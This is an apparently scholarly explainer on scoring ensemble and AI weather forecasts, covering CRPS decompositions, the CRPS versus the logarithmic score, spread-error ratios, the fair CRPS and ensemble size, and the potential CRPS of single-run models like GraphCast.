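
A forecaster who always issues climatology has perfect reliability and no resolution, as Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*. They split the Brier score into reliability and resolution for forecasts of winter temperatures at British weather stations. The Met Office's physics-based UK ensemble had more resolution than ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS, especially at short lead times, so its lead there did not come only from better-calibrated probabilities.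 In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) proved that all strictly proper scores can be split this way when the outcome can take finitely many values, and that better reliability and better resolution both improve the score.

For the CRPS, the difficulty is deciding how to recalibrate. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2024) compares five methods. In one example, a 52-member ensemble's one-day-ahead precipitation forecasts for Frankfurt Airport have a mean CRPS of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 1.21.

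| Method | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Hersbach's, slightly modified | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Each threshold separately | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Each quantile level separately | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Whole distributions, keeping their order | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Whole distributions, grouping identical forecasts | 0.75 | 1.21 |

For each gap between neighbouring members, Hersbach's method compares how often the outcome falls below the gap with the share of members below it. The method is quick and popular, but it defines resolution as the remainder, which can be negative. The last method is the most natural in theory but useless in practice, because when no two forecasts are identical, each group contains one forecast, and recalibrating that forecast replaces it with the outcome itself.

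Arnold and colleagues recommend the fourth method, which finds the best-scoring distributions without ever turning a higher original forecast into a lower one. It attributes almost half of the Frankfurt score to miscalibration, compared with a tenth under Hersbach's method. Part of that difference arises because the recalibration is fitted to the same outcomes used to score it, so a weather service that corrected its forecasts from past errors would gain less than 0.34. Reliability figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same method.

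Leutbecher and Haiden, in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, split the CRPS differently. They approximate forecasts and outcomes by normal distributions and trace a change in the score to the bias, the random error of the ensemble mean and the spread. In tests, an upgrade to ECMWF's physics-based model worsened the CRPS for tropical temperature at 250 hPa, about 10 km up, by several percent. Using their tool, they attributed 86% of this to a change in bias of less than 0.1 degrees and almost none to the spread, so the developers knew they had a small systematic error to fix and that the ensemble's representation of uncertainty had not deteriorated.

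### Normal distributions and the cost of a wrong spread

For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the integral has a closed form. With $u=(y-\mu)/\sigma$,

$$\text{CRPS}=\sigma\left[u\left(2\Phi(u)-1\right)+2\varphi(u)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right]$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the CDF of the standard normal distribution. When the outcome is exactly at the centre, the score is $0.23\,\sigma$, because the forecast also gave some probability to other values. At one standard deviation from the centre it is $0.60\,\sigma$, and at three it is $2.44\,\sigma$. Far from the centre, each further degree of error adds almost exactly one degree to the score.

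Propriety guarantees that the true distribution has the best expected score, but real forecasts are never exactly right, and a ranking usually compares forecasts that are wrong in different ways. Suppose the outcome has a true standard deviation of 1, and the forecasts are normal and correctly centred but have the wrong spread $\sigma$. The expected CRPS is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2(1+\sigma^2)}-\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}$$

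The most common alternative to the CRPS is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave to the outcome. When the forecast has the wrong spread, the expected logarithmic score exceeds the best possible value by $\ln\sigma+1/(2\sigma^2)-1/2$.

| Forecast spread | Expected CRPS | CRPS penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.046 | 0.81 |
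| 1 (correct) | 0.564 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.592 | 0.028 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.092 | 0.32 |

The overconfident forecast, with half the right spread, scores better on the CRPS than the vague one, with twice the right spread, but clearly worse on the logarithmic score. The difference comes from outcomes far from the centre. For a forecast with a spread of 0.5 degrees, an outcome 2 degrees from the centre is four standard deviations away. The logarithmic penalty grows with the square of that number, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to the distance. When a forecast is much too wide, its CRPS penalty grows in proportion to its width, but its logarithmic penalty grows only with the logarithm of the width.

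### CRPS or logarithmic score

The logarithmic score depends only on the density at the value that occurred. Suppose one forecast gives a 20% chance of 21°C and an 80% chance of 20°C, while another gives a 20% chance of 21°C and an 80% chance of 10°C. If 21°C occurs, both get the same logarithmic score, but the CRPS is 0.64 for the first and 7.04 for the second. Gneiting and Raftery report disagreement about which behaviour is right. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, while atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that give credit for a near miss.

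A second dispute is about outcomes to which the forecast gave zero probability. If one occurs, the logarithmic score is infinite. Supporters of the score say this penalty makes forecasters think carefully about unlikely events. Opponents reply that forecasters will add arbitrary small probabilities everywhere to avoid it.

Weather forecasters have largely settled on the CRPS over the logarithmic score for a practical reason. An ensemble is a list of values without a density, so an evaluator must assume a smooth shape before computing a logarithmic score, and the result depends on that assumption. The CRPS can be computed directly from the ensemble's values. It can also handle rainfall, where forecasts often give a substantial probability to exactly zero.

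### Does the CRPS favour overconfident forecasts?

In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) proved that the pattern in the table holds for the CRPS with any distribution, normal or not. A forecast that shrinks the distribution by a given factor always has a better expected CRPS than one that stretches it by the same factor.

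The CRPS penalty is the integral of the squared gap between the forecast CDF and the true one, so swapping forecast and truth leaves it unchanged. A forecast with spread 2 for a truth with spread 1 therefore has the same penalty as a forecast with spread 1 for a truth with spread 2. Halving both spreads in the second case gives a forecast with spread 0.5 for a truth with spread 1, and halves the integral. When the true spread is 1, the penalty at spread 2 must therefore be exactly twice the penalty at 0.5, which matches the table's values of 0.092 and 0.046. The logarithmic score favours the wider forecast for the normal and most other families of distributions examined, but not for all.

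Buchweitz and colleagues then looked for the effect in real rankings. The Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of deaths in each US state from dozens of teams. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading entries by the logarithmic score and by the CRPS, using forecasts from April 2020 to March 2023. The Hub's own combined forecast came first on both scores, but the order below it differed considerably. One team's model ranked sixth on the logarithmic score and second on the CRPS, while another dropped from fourth to eighth. The four entries with the widest forecasts all ranked at least as high on the logarithmic score as on the CRPS, and averaged two places higher. The four with the narrowest forecasts ranked at least as high on the CRPS, and averaged 1.75 places higher. Retail sales forecasts from the 50 best teams in the M5 forecasting competition showed the same tendency.

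These rankings confirm that the choice of score can change the order in a predictable direction, but they don't show which order is better, because a team with narrower forecasts than its rivals is not necessarily overconfident. A third test addresses this by comparing the spread with the truth. Buchweitz and colleagues took summer maximum temperatures from 30 climate models and corrected the mean at each place. Where the models' distributions were too wide, making them too narrow by the same factor lowered the CRPS penalty for all 30 models. Where the distributions were too narrow, making them too wide lowered the logarithmic penalty for all 30.

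The claim that the CRPS prefers overconfidence is true only when errors in spread are measured as ratios, which is a natural way to compare them. Half the right spread scores better than twice the right spread, but half a degree too little scores worse than half a degree too much, with an expected CRPS of 0.610 at a spread of 0.5 and 0.592 at 1.5. A wide forecast ties with the 0.5 forecast when its spread is 1.66.

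A forecaster who is unsure of the future spread can improve the expected CRPS by issuing a wider forecast, so the theorem does not mean that forecasters should narrow their forecasts to score better. Buchweitz and colleagues show this for an exponential distribution, where the forecaster knows the past distribution exactly but expects its spread to rise or fall by the same factor with equal probability. The same happens with a normal distribution whose standard deviation will be either 0.5 or 2 with equal probability. The best normal forecast then has a standard deviation of about 1.15 under the CRPS and 1.46 under the logarithmic score, so both scores reward some extra width as a hedge, but the CRPS rewards less.

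Leutbecher and Haiden warn that developers who tune a biased ensemble on the CRPS alone will also end up with too much spread, because the extra spread partly compensates for the bias. If the centre of a normal forecast is off by one true standard deviation, the expected CRPS is best when the forecast's standard deviation is about 1.47 times the true one. Users who then remove the bias are left with a forecast that is almost 50% too wide. Leutbecher and Haiden recommend that developers also compute the CRPS after correcting the bias.

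The strongest evidence against a general tendency to overconfidence comes from WeatherNext 2, a model trained on the CRPS. Wessel and colleagues mention the concern about overconfidence and report that the model was well calibrated for land temperatures in 2022, including extremes, and that its calibration held whether it forecast a small or a large spread. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares two wrong spreads. A network that can adjust its spread freely and has enough data gets its lowest expected CRPS at the correct spread.

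The overconfident system in that comparison was the raw physics-based ensemble, whose spread was only 65–70% of its typical error at short lead times and about 88% at five days. CRPS penalises this only slightly. In the normal example, a spread of 0.7 raises the expected score by less than 3%, although far too many outcomes fall outside the forecast range. So the statistical correction that lowered the ensemble's CRPS by 14% probably worked mostly by centring the forecasts better rather than widening them.

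## How the two scores are related for an ensemble

An evaluator can compute both the RMSE of an ensemble's mean and the CRPS of the distribution of its members. If the ensemble has the right spread, the two scores are nearly proportional. Real ensembles often have the wrong spread, which can make the two scores rank systems differently.

### The ideal ensemble

In an ideal ensemble, the members and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If there are very many members, their average is $\mu$. The outcome and the members then have the same root-mean-square distance $\sigma$ from the ensemble mean, so the RMSE of the ensemble mean equals the spread.

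A single member's RMSE is $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, because its variance adds to that of the outcome, as in the London example. According to *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), Leith derived this result in 1974, and Weyn and colleagues demonstrated it for an ensemble of AI models in 2021.

For the CRPS, the form with average distances gives the answer almost at once. The distance between a member and the outcome has the same average as the distance between two members, so

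$$\text{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|$$

The CRPS of an ideal ensemble is half the mean absolute error of one of its members, whatever the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution, two independent draws are $2\sigma/\sqrt\pi$ apart on average, so the CRPS is $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, or 0.564 times the spread. Other shapes give similar factors, such as 0.52 for the ten London temperatures and 0.50 for an exponential distribution. The factor cannot exceed 0.577, the value for a uniform distribution.

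An ideal ensemble therefore beats a single run of the same model by more on CRPS than on RMSE. Its CRPS is 50% lower than the single run's, while the RMSE of its mean is 29% lower.

In practice, the spread differs between places and days. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast verification*, worked out how this changes the relation. RMSE averages the squares of the spreads before taking the root, while CRPS averages the spreads themselves. For ideal ensembles with normal distributions,

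$$\frac{\text{CRPS}}{\text{RMSE of the mean}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+h}}$$

where $h$ is the variance of the spread divided by the square of its average. They tested the relation on simulated two-dimensional turbulence, with ensembles that were ideal by construction. The ratio differed from the constant-spread value by less than a factor of two. In a run with 48 members, the variation in spread accounted for nearly all of the difference, although the distributions were no longer normal.

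CRPS and RMSE can therefore rank even two ideal ensembles differently. Suppose half of all days are calm and half are stormy. One system has a spread of 0.8 degrees on calm days and 3.0 on stormy days, and the other has 1.0 and 2.9. The first has the better CRPS, 1.07 against 1.10, but the second has the better RMSE, 2.17 against 2.20. RMSE squares the errors, which gives more weight to the stormy days, when the second system is better.

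### A reversal caused by spread

The RMSE of the ensemble mean depends only on the centre of the ensemble. Doubling every member's distance from the mean would change CRPS but not RMSE. In the following example, both systems have many members, normal errors and no bias.

| System | RMSE of the ensemble mean | Spread | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.00** | 0.50 | 0.610 |
| B | 1.05 | 1.05 | **0.592** |

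System A has the more accurate mean, but its spread is half what it should be. System B has a 5% higher RMSE and the correct spread, and its CRPS is 3% lower. A's overconfidence raises its CRPS as much as an 8% larger error would, so B would still have the lower CRPS even if its RMSE were 1.08.

Someone who uses the ensemble members without correction should choose B. A weather service that corrects forecasts statistically should choose A, because doubling A's spread lowers its CRPS to 0.564. In the CRPS decomposition, A has more resolution and B has better reliability.

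Such a reversal happens only when the spread is badly wrong or the two systems' means are almost equally accurate. If the spread is 90% of the typical error, the CRPS is 0.3% above its best value for that error, and at 80% it is 1.1% above. When one system's mean is 10% more accurate than another's, moderate differences in spread will not change the ranking.

### Error, spread and bias in one formula

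Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, give a general formula for normal distributions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the standard deviation of the ensemble mean's error, $s$ the spread divided by $\varepsilon$, and $b$ the bias divided by $\varepsilon$. The expected CRPS is

$$C=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt\pi}\left[\sqrt{2+2s^2}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{b^2}{2+2s^2}\right)+\sqrt\pi\,b\;\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{2+2s^2}}\right)-s\right]$$

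Here erf is the error function, which is related to the normal CDF. With no bias and the right spread, the bracket equals 1 and the formula reduces to $\varepsilon/\sqrt\pi$. With $\varepsilon=1$, $s=0.5$ and $b=0$, it gives system A's CRPS of 0.610.

Bias raises both scores by about the same percentage. If the spread is right and the bias is half of $\varepsilon$, both the CRPS and the RMSE of the mean rise by about 12%. So a difference in bias is seldom the main reason the two scores rank a pair of systems differently.

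Leutbecher and Haiden's tool breaks down a change in the CRPS by varying one quantity at a time in this formula. Going from A to B, the larger error first raises the CRPS by 0.030, and the better spread then lowers it by 0.048. If the spread changes first, the steps are slightly different, at −0.046 and +0.028. For the ECMWF upgrade that worsened tropical temperature forecasts, the tool attributed 14% of the change to a larger random error and the rest to bias. Leutbecher and Haiden explain that the small change in bias mattered because the bias was about as large as the random error.

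The formula assumes that the spread and the typical error at a given place and lead time are the same every day. Leutbecher and Haiden checked it against the exact CRPS for five-day forecasts of 850 hPa temperature in the summer of 2019. They conclude that it works well for upper-air variables and that day-to-day changes in spread have a rather weak effect on the CRPS. Leung and colleagues found a stronger effect in turbulence, but they averaged over places as well as dates, while the tool treats each place separately. Neither test covers rainfall, whose distribution is far from normal.

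### The spread-error ratio

The usual check on an ensemble's spread is to divide it by the RMSE of the ensemble mean. An ideal ensemble should give 1, after a small correction. With $M$ members, the ensemble mean varies around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/M$, and this adds to the variance of the outcome. The expected squared error is therefore $\sigma^2(1+1/M)$, and the corrected ratio is

$$\text{SER}=\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\;\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{RMSE of the mean}}$$

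This version computes the spread with the divisor $M-1$. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) uses the divisor $M$ and compensates with the factor $\sqrt{(M+1)/(M-1)}$. The two versions are equal, but combining the spread from one with the factor from the other makes an ideal ten-member ensemble appear about 5% too narrow or too wide.

Bias and observation errors can both lower the ratio below 1, which forecasters usually read as a sign that the ensemble is too narrow. If an ideal ensemble has a spread of 1 degree, an added bias of 0.5 degrees lowers the ratio to 0.89. Random thermometer errors of 0.5 degrees have the same effect. To correct for bias, an evaluator can subtract the average error at each place before computing the ratio. For observation errors, Leutbecher suggests adding random noise of the same size to the ensemble members.

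A ratio of 1 does not prove that the spread is right either. An ensemble may be too wide on calm days and too narrow on stormy ones, with the two faults cancelling in the average. In training slides, Leutbecher recommends grouping the cases by ensemble variance and comparing spread with error within each group. Comparing them case by case is less informative because the error in one case is a single draw, which is often small even when the spread is large. Whitaker and Loughe (1998) note in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and error.

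Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, describe a fault that is harder to see, in which errors in an ensemble's variance and correlations can offset each other. In a reliable ensemble, each member has the same long-term mean and variance as the weather, and members correlate with the outcome as strongly as they do with each other. Suppose instead that the weather has a standard deviation of 1 and each member has 1.25, while members correlate at 0.74 with each other and 0.70 with the outcome. With many members, the spread and the RMSE of the mean are then both 0.64, so their ratio is 1 even though the ensemble is unreliable.

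This ensemble's forecasts are too extreme, so when it predicts an unusually warm day, the day tends to be less warm than predicted. Multiplying the ensemble mean's departures from climatology by 0.76 and narrowing the spread to match lowers the CRPS by 9%. Dirkson and Buehner show that rank histograms, which count how often the outcome falls between each pair of neighbouring members, can also fail to reveal this fault, as can the reliability part of Hersbach's CRPS decomposition. Leutbecher and Haiden's formula can't detect it either, because its only inputs are error, spread and bias. Dirkson and Buehner therefore recommend checking the long-term mean, the variance and the correlations separately. They warn that weather centres can make their forecasts worse by tuning ensembles to the spread-error ratio alone.

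### The number of members

The standard CRPS treats $M$ members as the complete forecast distribution. Its second term therefore includes the zero distance from each member to itself. Leutbecher (2017), in *Ensemble size*, gives the expected score for $M$ independent members:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\text{CRPS}_M=\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\frac{M-1}{2M}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

In an ideal ensemble, the average distance between a member and the observation equals the average distance between two different members, and the CRPS is $1+1/M$ times that of an infinite ensemble. The RMSE of the ensemble mean is larger by only the square root of that factor.

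| Members | Increase in standard CRPS | Increase in RMSE of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 22% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

The increase in CRPS is proportional to the average distance between members, so it is smaller for a narrow ensemble than for a wide one. This rewards overconfidence in small ensembles. If a system draws its members independently from a normal distribution with the correct mean, the spread with the best expected score is only 83% of the true spread for ten members and 38% for two. Training a network on the standard CRPS with two members at a time would therefore make it badly overconfident.

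### The fair CRPS

The fair CRPS removes this effect by averaging only over pairs of different members:

$$\text{fair CRPS}=\frac1M\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}|x_i-x_j|$$

In the example with members 18, 20 and 23°C and an outcome of 21°C, the first term is still 2 degrees, but the average distance between members is now 10/3 degrees. Subtracting half of that, 1.667, gives a fair CRPS of 0.333, compared with 0.889 for the standard version. Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, show that the gap is always the subtracted term divided by $M$, here 1.667/3, or 0.556.

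If the members are independent draws, the fair CRPS has the same expected value for any number of members. ECMWF has used this property to save computing time, testing how well fair scores from 2 to 8 members predict the change in CRPS at the operational ensemble size. The fair score removes the systematic effect of ensemble size but not the random variation. In Zamo and Naveau's simulations with a fixed outcome, about half of the estimates from single forecasts with fewer than 50 members were wrong by more than 10%. Averages over several hundred forecasts were much more accurate.

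Zamo and Naveau recommend the fair CRPS for estimating what a system could achieve with unlimited members, and the standard CRPS for judging the ensemble that users actually receive. The software library scoringrules uses the standard version by default, because people generally have to make decisions with the members they have. A ten-member ensemble gives a worse forecast than a hundred-member ensemble from the same system, and the standard score should reflect that. But a comparison of two models should not depend on how many members each centre ran.

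### A weakness of the fair version in training

In a single forecast, the values of the lowest and highest members do not affect the fair CRPS if the outcome lies between them. In the example, replacing 18 and 23°C with 0 and 40°C leaves the score at 0.333. With only two members, the fair CRPS is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, however far apart they are. This does no harm in an average over many forecasts with independent members, because the outcome sometimes falls outside the range and the wide ensemble is then penalized for its width.

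It can cause trouble when a network learns by minimising the score. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, describe the extreme case: if all members but one equal the outcome, the remaining member can take any value without penalty. The developers of AIFS-CRPS therefore introduced an "almost fair" CRPS, a weighted average of the two versions:

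$$\text{almost fair CRPS}=\alpha\,\text{fair CRPS}+(1-\alpha)\,\text{CRPS}$$

With $\alpha=0.95$, the value in the 2026 experiments, the three-member example scores 0.361. Moving the highest member from 23 to 40°C raises this to 0.456, so the score now penalizes the stray member. The small share of the standard score reintroduces little of its bias. In the two-member case, the spread that scores best is 95% of the true spread, compared with 38% under the standard CRPS.

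Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) describe a different remedy in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*. They trained one version of NVIDIA's ATLAS model with two members at a time and added a second CRPS term for the amplitudes of waves of different lengths. They report that this stabilised the training without a mixture of fair and standard scores.

### Members that depend on each other

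The fair CRPS is fair only if the members are independent draws given the starting conditions. Roberts considers this assumption a good approximation for raw physics-based ensembles. But it fails when a correction method adjusts the members jointly, and the fair score can then reward too much spread.

Roberts shows this with a method that rescales the ensemble mean and the members' distances from it. For an ideal ten-member ensemble whose predictable and unpredictable variations are equally large, the settings with the best expected fair CRPS stretch those distances by 23%. The score improves by about 1.5%, but the spread-error ratio rises from 1 to 1.24. Stretching the distances this way can improve the score because every corrected member depends on the same sample mean.

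Roberts found the same problem with a neural network that lets members exchange information, applied to ECMWF's forecasts of weekly mean temperature. The results depended on the number of members, and apparent gains in the fair CRPS could come with too much spread. An alternative network corrected each member separately, using that member's full trajectory. It reduced biases, and the forecasts stayed at least as reliable whether training used 3 or 9 members and the forecasts had 9 or 100. Reports of a fair CRPS for a system that processes its members together should therefore include a check of the spread.

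### Comparing ensembles of different sizes

Evaluators often correct the CRPS for ensemble size but not the RMSE of the ensemble mean. Brenowitz and colleagues did this for lagged ensembles, whose nine members start at different times, and note that the uncorrected RMSE favours small ensembles with too little spread. If two nine-member ensembles have equally good centres, but one has the right spread and the other has half that spread, the narrower one has an RMSE almost 4% lower because its sample mean varies less.

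The uncorrected RMSE also favours the larger of two ensembles. In the next example, both systems are ideal and have normal distributions, but the ten-member system has better information, so its distribution is 3% narrower.

| Score | 10 members, true spread 0.97 | 50 members, true spread 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair CRPS | **0.547** | 0.564 |
| Standard CRPS | 0.602 | **0.575** |
| RMSE of the mean | 1.017 | **1.010** |

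If a paper reported the fair CRPS beside the usual RMSE, the two scores would disagree simply because only the CRPS had been corrected for ensemble size. Readers might mistakenly look for the cause in the forecasts.

Brenowitz and colleagues write that the literature documents no clear alternative to the usual RMSE. For independent members, however, the algebra above lets us correct it by subtracting the members' variance (with the divisor $M-1$) divided by $M$ from the squared error of the mean, then averaging and taking the square root. In the example, the corrected values are 0.97 and 1.00, which rank the systems in the same order as the fair CRPS. Giving both systems the same number of members also removes the advantage of size, but not the advantage of narrow ensembles.

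The bias is too small to matter in most comparisons between large ensembles. Kossaifi and colleagues report the fair CRPS alongside an uncorrected RMSE for 56 members, and point out that the bias is slightly smaller than with the more common 50. For an ideal ensemble, the RMSE differs by about 0.1% between those two sizes. It differs by almost 4% between 10 and 50 members, which is as large as many of the improvements that developers report for new models.

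## Scoring single-run models as probability forecasts

An AI model trained on squared error forecasts roughly the conditional mean, while HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather, so comparing their RMSE is not like for like. Switching to the CRPS does not solve this by itself, because the CRPS of a single-valued forecast is its absolute error, which favours the median. Two groups of researchers each converted the output of both kinds of model into probability forecasts, using the same method for every model, and compared their CRPS. The two groups used different methods and reached different conclusions about GraphCast.

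### Lagged ensembles

Brenowitz and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, revived the lagged ensemble, which Hoffman and Kalnay introduced in 1983. Their version has nine members that start 12 hours apart and are valid at the same time, so a "five-day" ensemble contains forecasts with lead times from 3 to 7 days. Because four of the nine start after the nominal starting time, nobody could issue such a forecast in real time, but an evaluator can assemble one from any archive of past single runs.

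This method requires much less data. Brenowitz and colleagues estimate that a single variable from one ensemble member takes up 70 GB for 600 starting times, so 50 members take up about 3.5 TB. The method also has no perturbations to tune. If two centres perturb their models differently, a difference in CRPS may come from the perturbations rather than the models.

They scored forecasts that started between January and October 2018 against ERA5, for lead times of two to eight days. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather beat HRES on the RMSE of single runs, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. The three models were almost tied on the CRPS of the lagged ensembles, and Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for 500 hPa geopotential at many lead times. The RMSE of the ensemble means was also nearly equal.

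The change comes from the distance between ensemble members. The CRPS is the members' average error minus half the average distance between them. Smooth forecasts from successive start times resemble each other, so the CRPS subtracts little. GraphCast's lagged ensemble had the smallest spread of the three for a given accuracy of the ensemble mean.

### Training over many time steps

GraphCast forecasts in six-hour steps, and its developers trained it on errors accumulated over up to 12 steps, or three days. Squared error at three days rewards a network for removing whatever it cannot predict that far ahead. Brenowitz and colleagues suspected that this training explained GraphCast's small spread, and tested the idea on SFNO, an NVIDIA model that also takes six-hour steps. They first trained SFNO on single steps, then continued training it over 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 steps, and scored versions from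 each stage.

For temperature at 850 hPa, longer training lowered the single-run RMSE considerably, until it approached that of HRES. The CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean improved much less, and the spread fell steadily relative to the error. Even the small gain in CRPS is probably overstated, because this test used the standard CRPS, which favours narrow ensembles when there are only nine members.

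Training over many steps need not reduce spread. Subich and colleagues replaced squared error with a loss function that does not reward smoothing, then compared versions of GraphCast trained over one step and over twelve. At longer lead times, the two versions had similar ratios of spread to error for most variables. Squared error therefore seems to cause the reduced spread, and training over more steps strengthens its effect.

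A network's design also affects ensemble spread. SFNO works internally on a coarser grid than its output, and Brenowitz and colleagues increased the spread by making that internal grid finer. Skill did not improve significantly, although training at the finest setting took 89 hours on 64 processors instead of about 7 hours.

### From single forecasts to distributions

Gneiting and colleagues convert a model's single-run forecasts into probability forecasts by looking back over a test period at what happened when the model forecast high or low values. They use only forecasts with the lead time in question. The method, isotonic distributional regression, comes from Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019). It assumes only that the chance of exceeding any given threshold stays the same or rises as the forecast rises.

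The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the cases from the lowest forecast to the highest.
2. For each threshold, write 1 if the outcome was at or below it and 0 if it was above. Under the assumption, the chance of staying at or below the threshold cannot rise as the forecast rises.
3. Wherever the numbers do rise, replace the neighbouring values with their average. Repeat this until they never rise.
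4. Read across each row to get the CDF for that forecast.

Here are four temperature forecasts and their outcomes, in °C:

| Forecast | Outcome | ≤ 17 | ≤ 19 | ≤ 19 after averaging | ≤ 21 | ≤ 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the threshold of 19°C needs averaging. The forecasts of 18 and 20°C both become a distribution with equal chances of 19 and 21°C, while the forecasts of 16 and 22°C become certainties of 17 and 24°C. For cases sorted by forecast, the result at threshold $z$ can also be written as

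$$\hat F_j(z)=\min_{k\le j}\;\max_{l\ge j}\;\frac{1}{l-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{l}\mathbf 1\{y_i\le z\}$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y_i\le z\}$ is the 1 or 0 from step 2.

The potential CRPS is the average CRPS of these distributions on the same cases. In the example, the two middle cases score 0.5°C each and the others score zero, which gives 0.25°C. The original forecasts had a mean absolute error of 1.75°C.

Henzi and colleagues proved that exactly one set of distributions minimises the average CRPS under the ordering assumption, and that this procedure finds it. The same set is also the best under a large class of other proper scores, so an evaluator does not have to pick a conversion to suit the score. The potential CRPS inherits several useful properties:

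- It depends only on the order of the forecasts. Adding five degrees to every forecast, or doubling its departure from the average, changes nothing. This is why the four series in Gneiting and colleagues' simulation all score the same.
- It is zero only when the outcome never falls as the forecast rises.
- It cannot exceed the CRPS of the overall distribution of the test outcomes, which is half the average distance between two outcomes. In the example that is 1.44°C.

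The ordering assumption is rarely exactly true. If a higher forecast goes with a normal distribution that is wider as well as warmer, its CDF crosses that of the lower forecast, and very cold outcomes become more likely as the forecast rises. Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022), who adapted the method to single-valued forecasts in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, argue that this matters little because spread usually varies only mildly, so the CDFs cross far out in the tails.

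### Results on WeatherBench 2

Gneiting and colleagues used the WeatherBench 2 forecasts for 2020 to compute the potential CRPS for sea-level pressure, 2-metre temperature and 10-metre wind speed at lead times of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days. They converted the single-run forecasts into probability forecasts separately in each grid cell, with about 730 cases per cell. In their cleanest comparison, all three models started from ECMWF's operational analysis, which was also the verification reference.

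GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS in all 15 combinations of variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind, but lost to it on temperature.

Part of GraphCast's lead may come from its training data. Biegert and colleagues point out that Google had fine-tuned this version on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. But a version that started from ERA5 and whose training data ended in 2019 also came first for pressure and wind. For temperature, the order depended on the verification reference. AI models do not always score better on this measure. When Gneiting and colleagues applied it to forecasts for 2017 and 2018 from the first WeatherBench, the physics-based models scored far better than the neural networks of the time.

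They also checked whether the potential CRPS of a single run indicates how well a real ensemble would do. In each grid cell, they compared the potential CRPS of HRES with the CRPS of the IFS ensemble. The values were close, with correlations near 1. The potential CRPS was slightly too low one day ahead and too high at seven and ten days.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores are larger where the weather is more variable. Even the CRPS of climatology would correlate with the ensemble's CRPS across the globe. The fact that the two scores are nearly equal in size is stronger evidence. But this comparison is between one physics-based model and its own ensemble, so it does not establish that potential CRPS would correctly rank the ensembles of two different models.

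### Why the methods disagree about GraphCast

The two methods treat smoothness differently, which a simple calculation can show. Suppose that a temperature varies around its average with a standard deviation of 4 degrees and that all distributions are normal. The unpredictable share of the variance grows in proportion to lead time, from nothing at the start to half at five days and all of it at ten. A smooth model always issues the conditional mean. A realistic model has the same information, but each of its runs is a random draw from the outcomes that are still possible. For a lead time of five days, the scores in degrees are:

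| Score | Smooth model | Realistic model |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of a single run | **2.83** | 4.00 |
| Fair CRPS of a nine-member lagged ensemble | 1.62 | **1.45** |
| Potential CRPS | **1.60** | 1.95 |

The realistic model scores 10% better than the smooth model when both are scored as lagged ensembles, because the smooth model's members are too close together. On the potential CRPS, the smooth model scores 18% better. The conversion used for the potential CRPS can correct a forecast's amplitude, but it cannot remove the random variation in a single run.

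Potential CRPS therefore makes the comparison fair only for some purposes. Its penalty for random variation is right for someone who will receive only one run, because that variation makes the run less informative. The penalty is misleading when choosing a model on which to build an ensemble, because an ideal ensemble of runs from the realistic model would have a CRPS of 1.60, the same as the smooth model's after conversion.

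HRES starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere's state, so at short lead times it stays close to the ensemble mean and is not quite a random draw. Later it behaves more like any other member, which may partly explain why its potential CRPS was too high at seven and ten days. Gneiting and colleagues attribute the difference to information that only the ensemble contains, for example about coming weather regimes.

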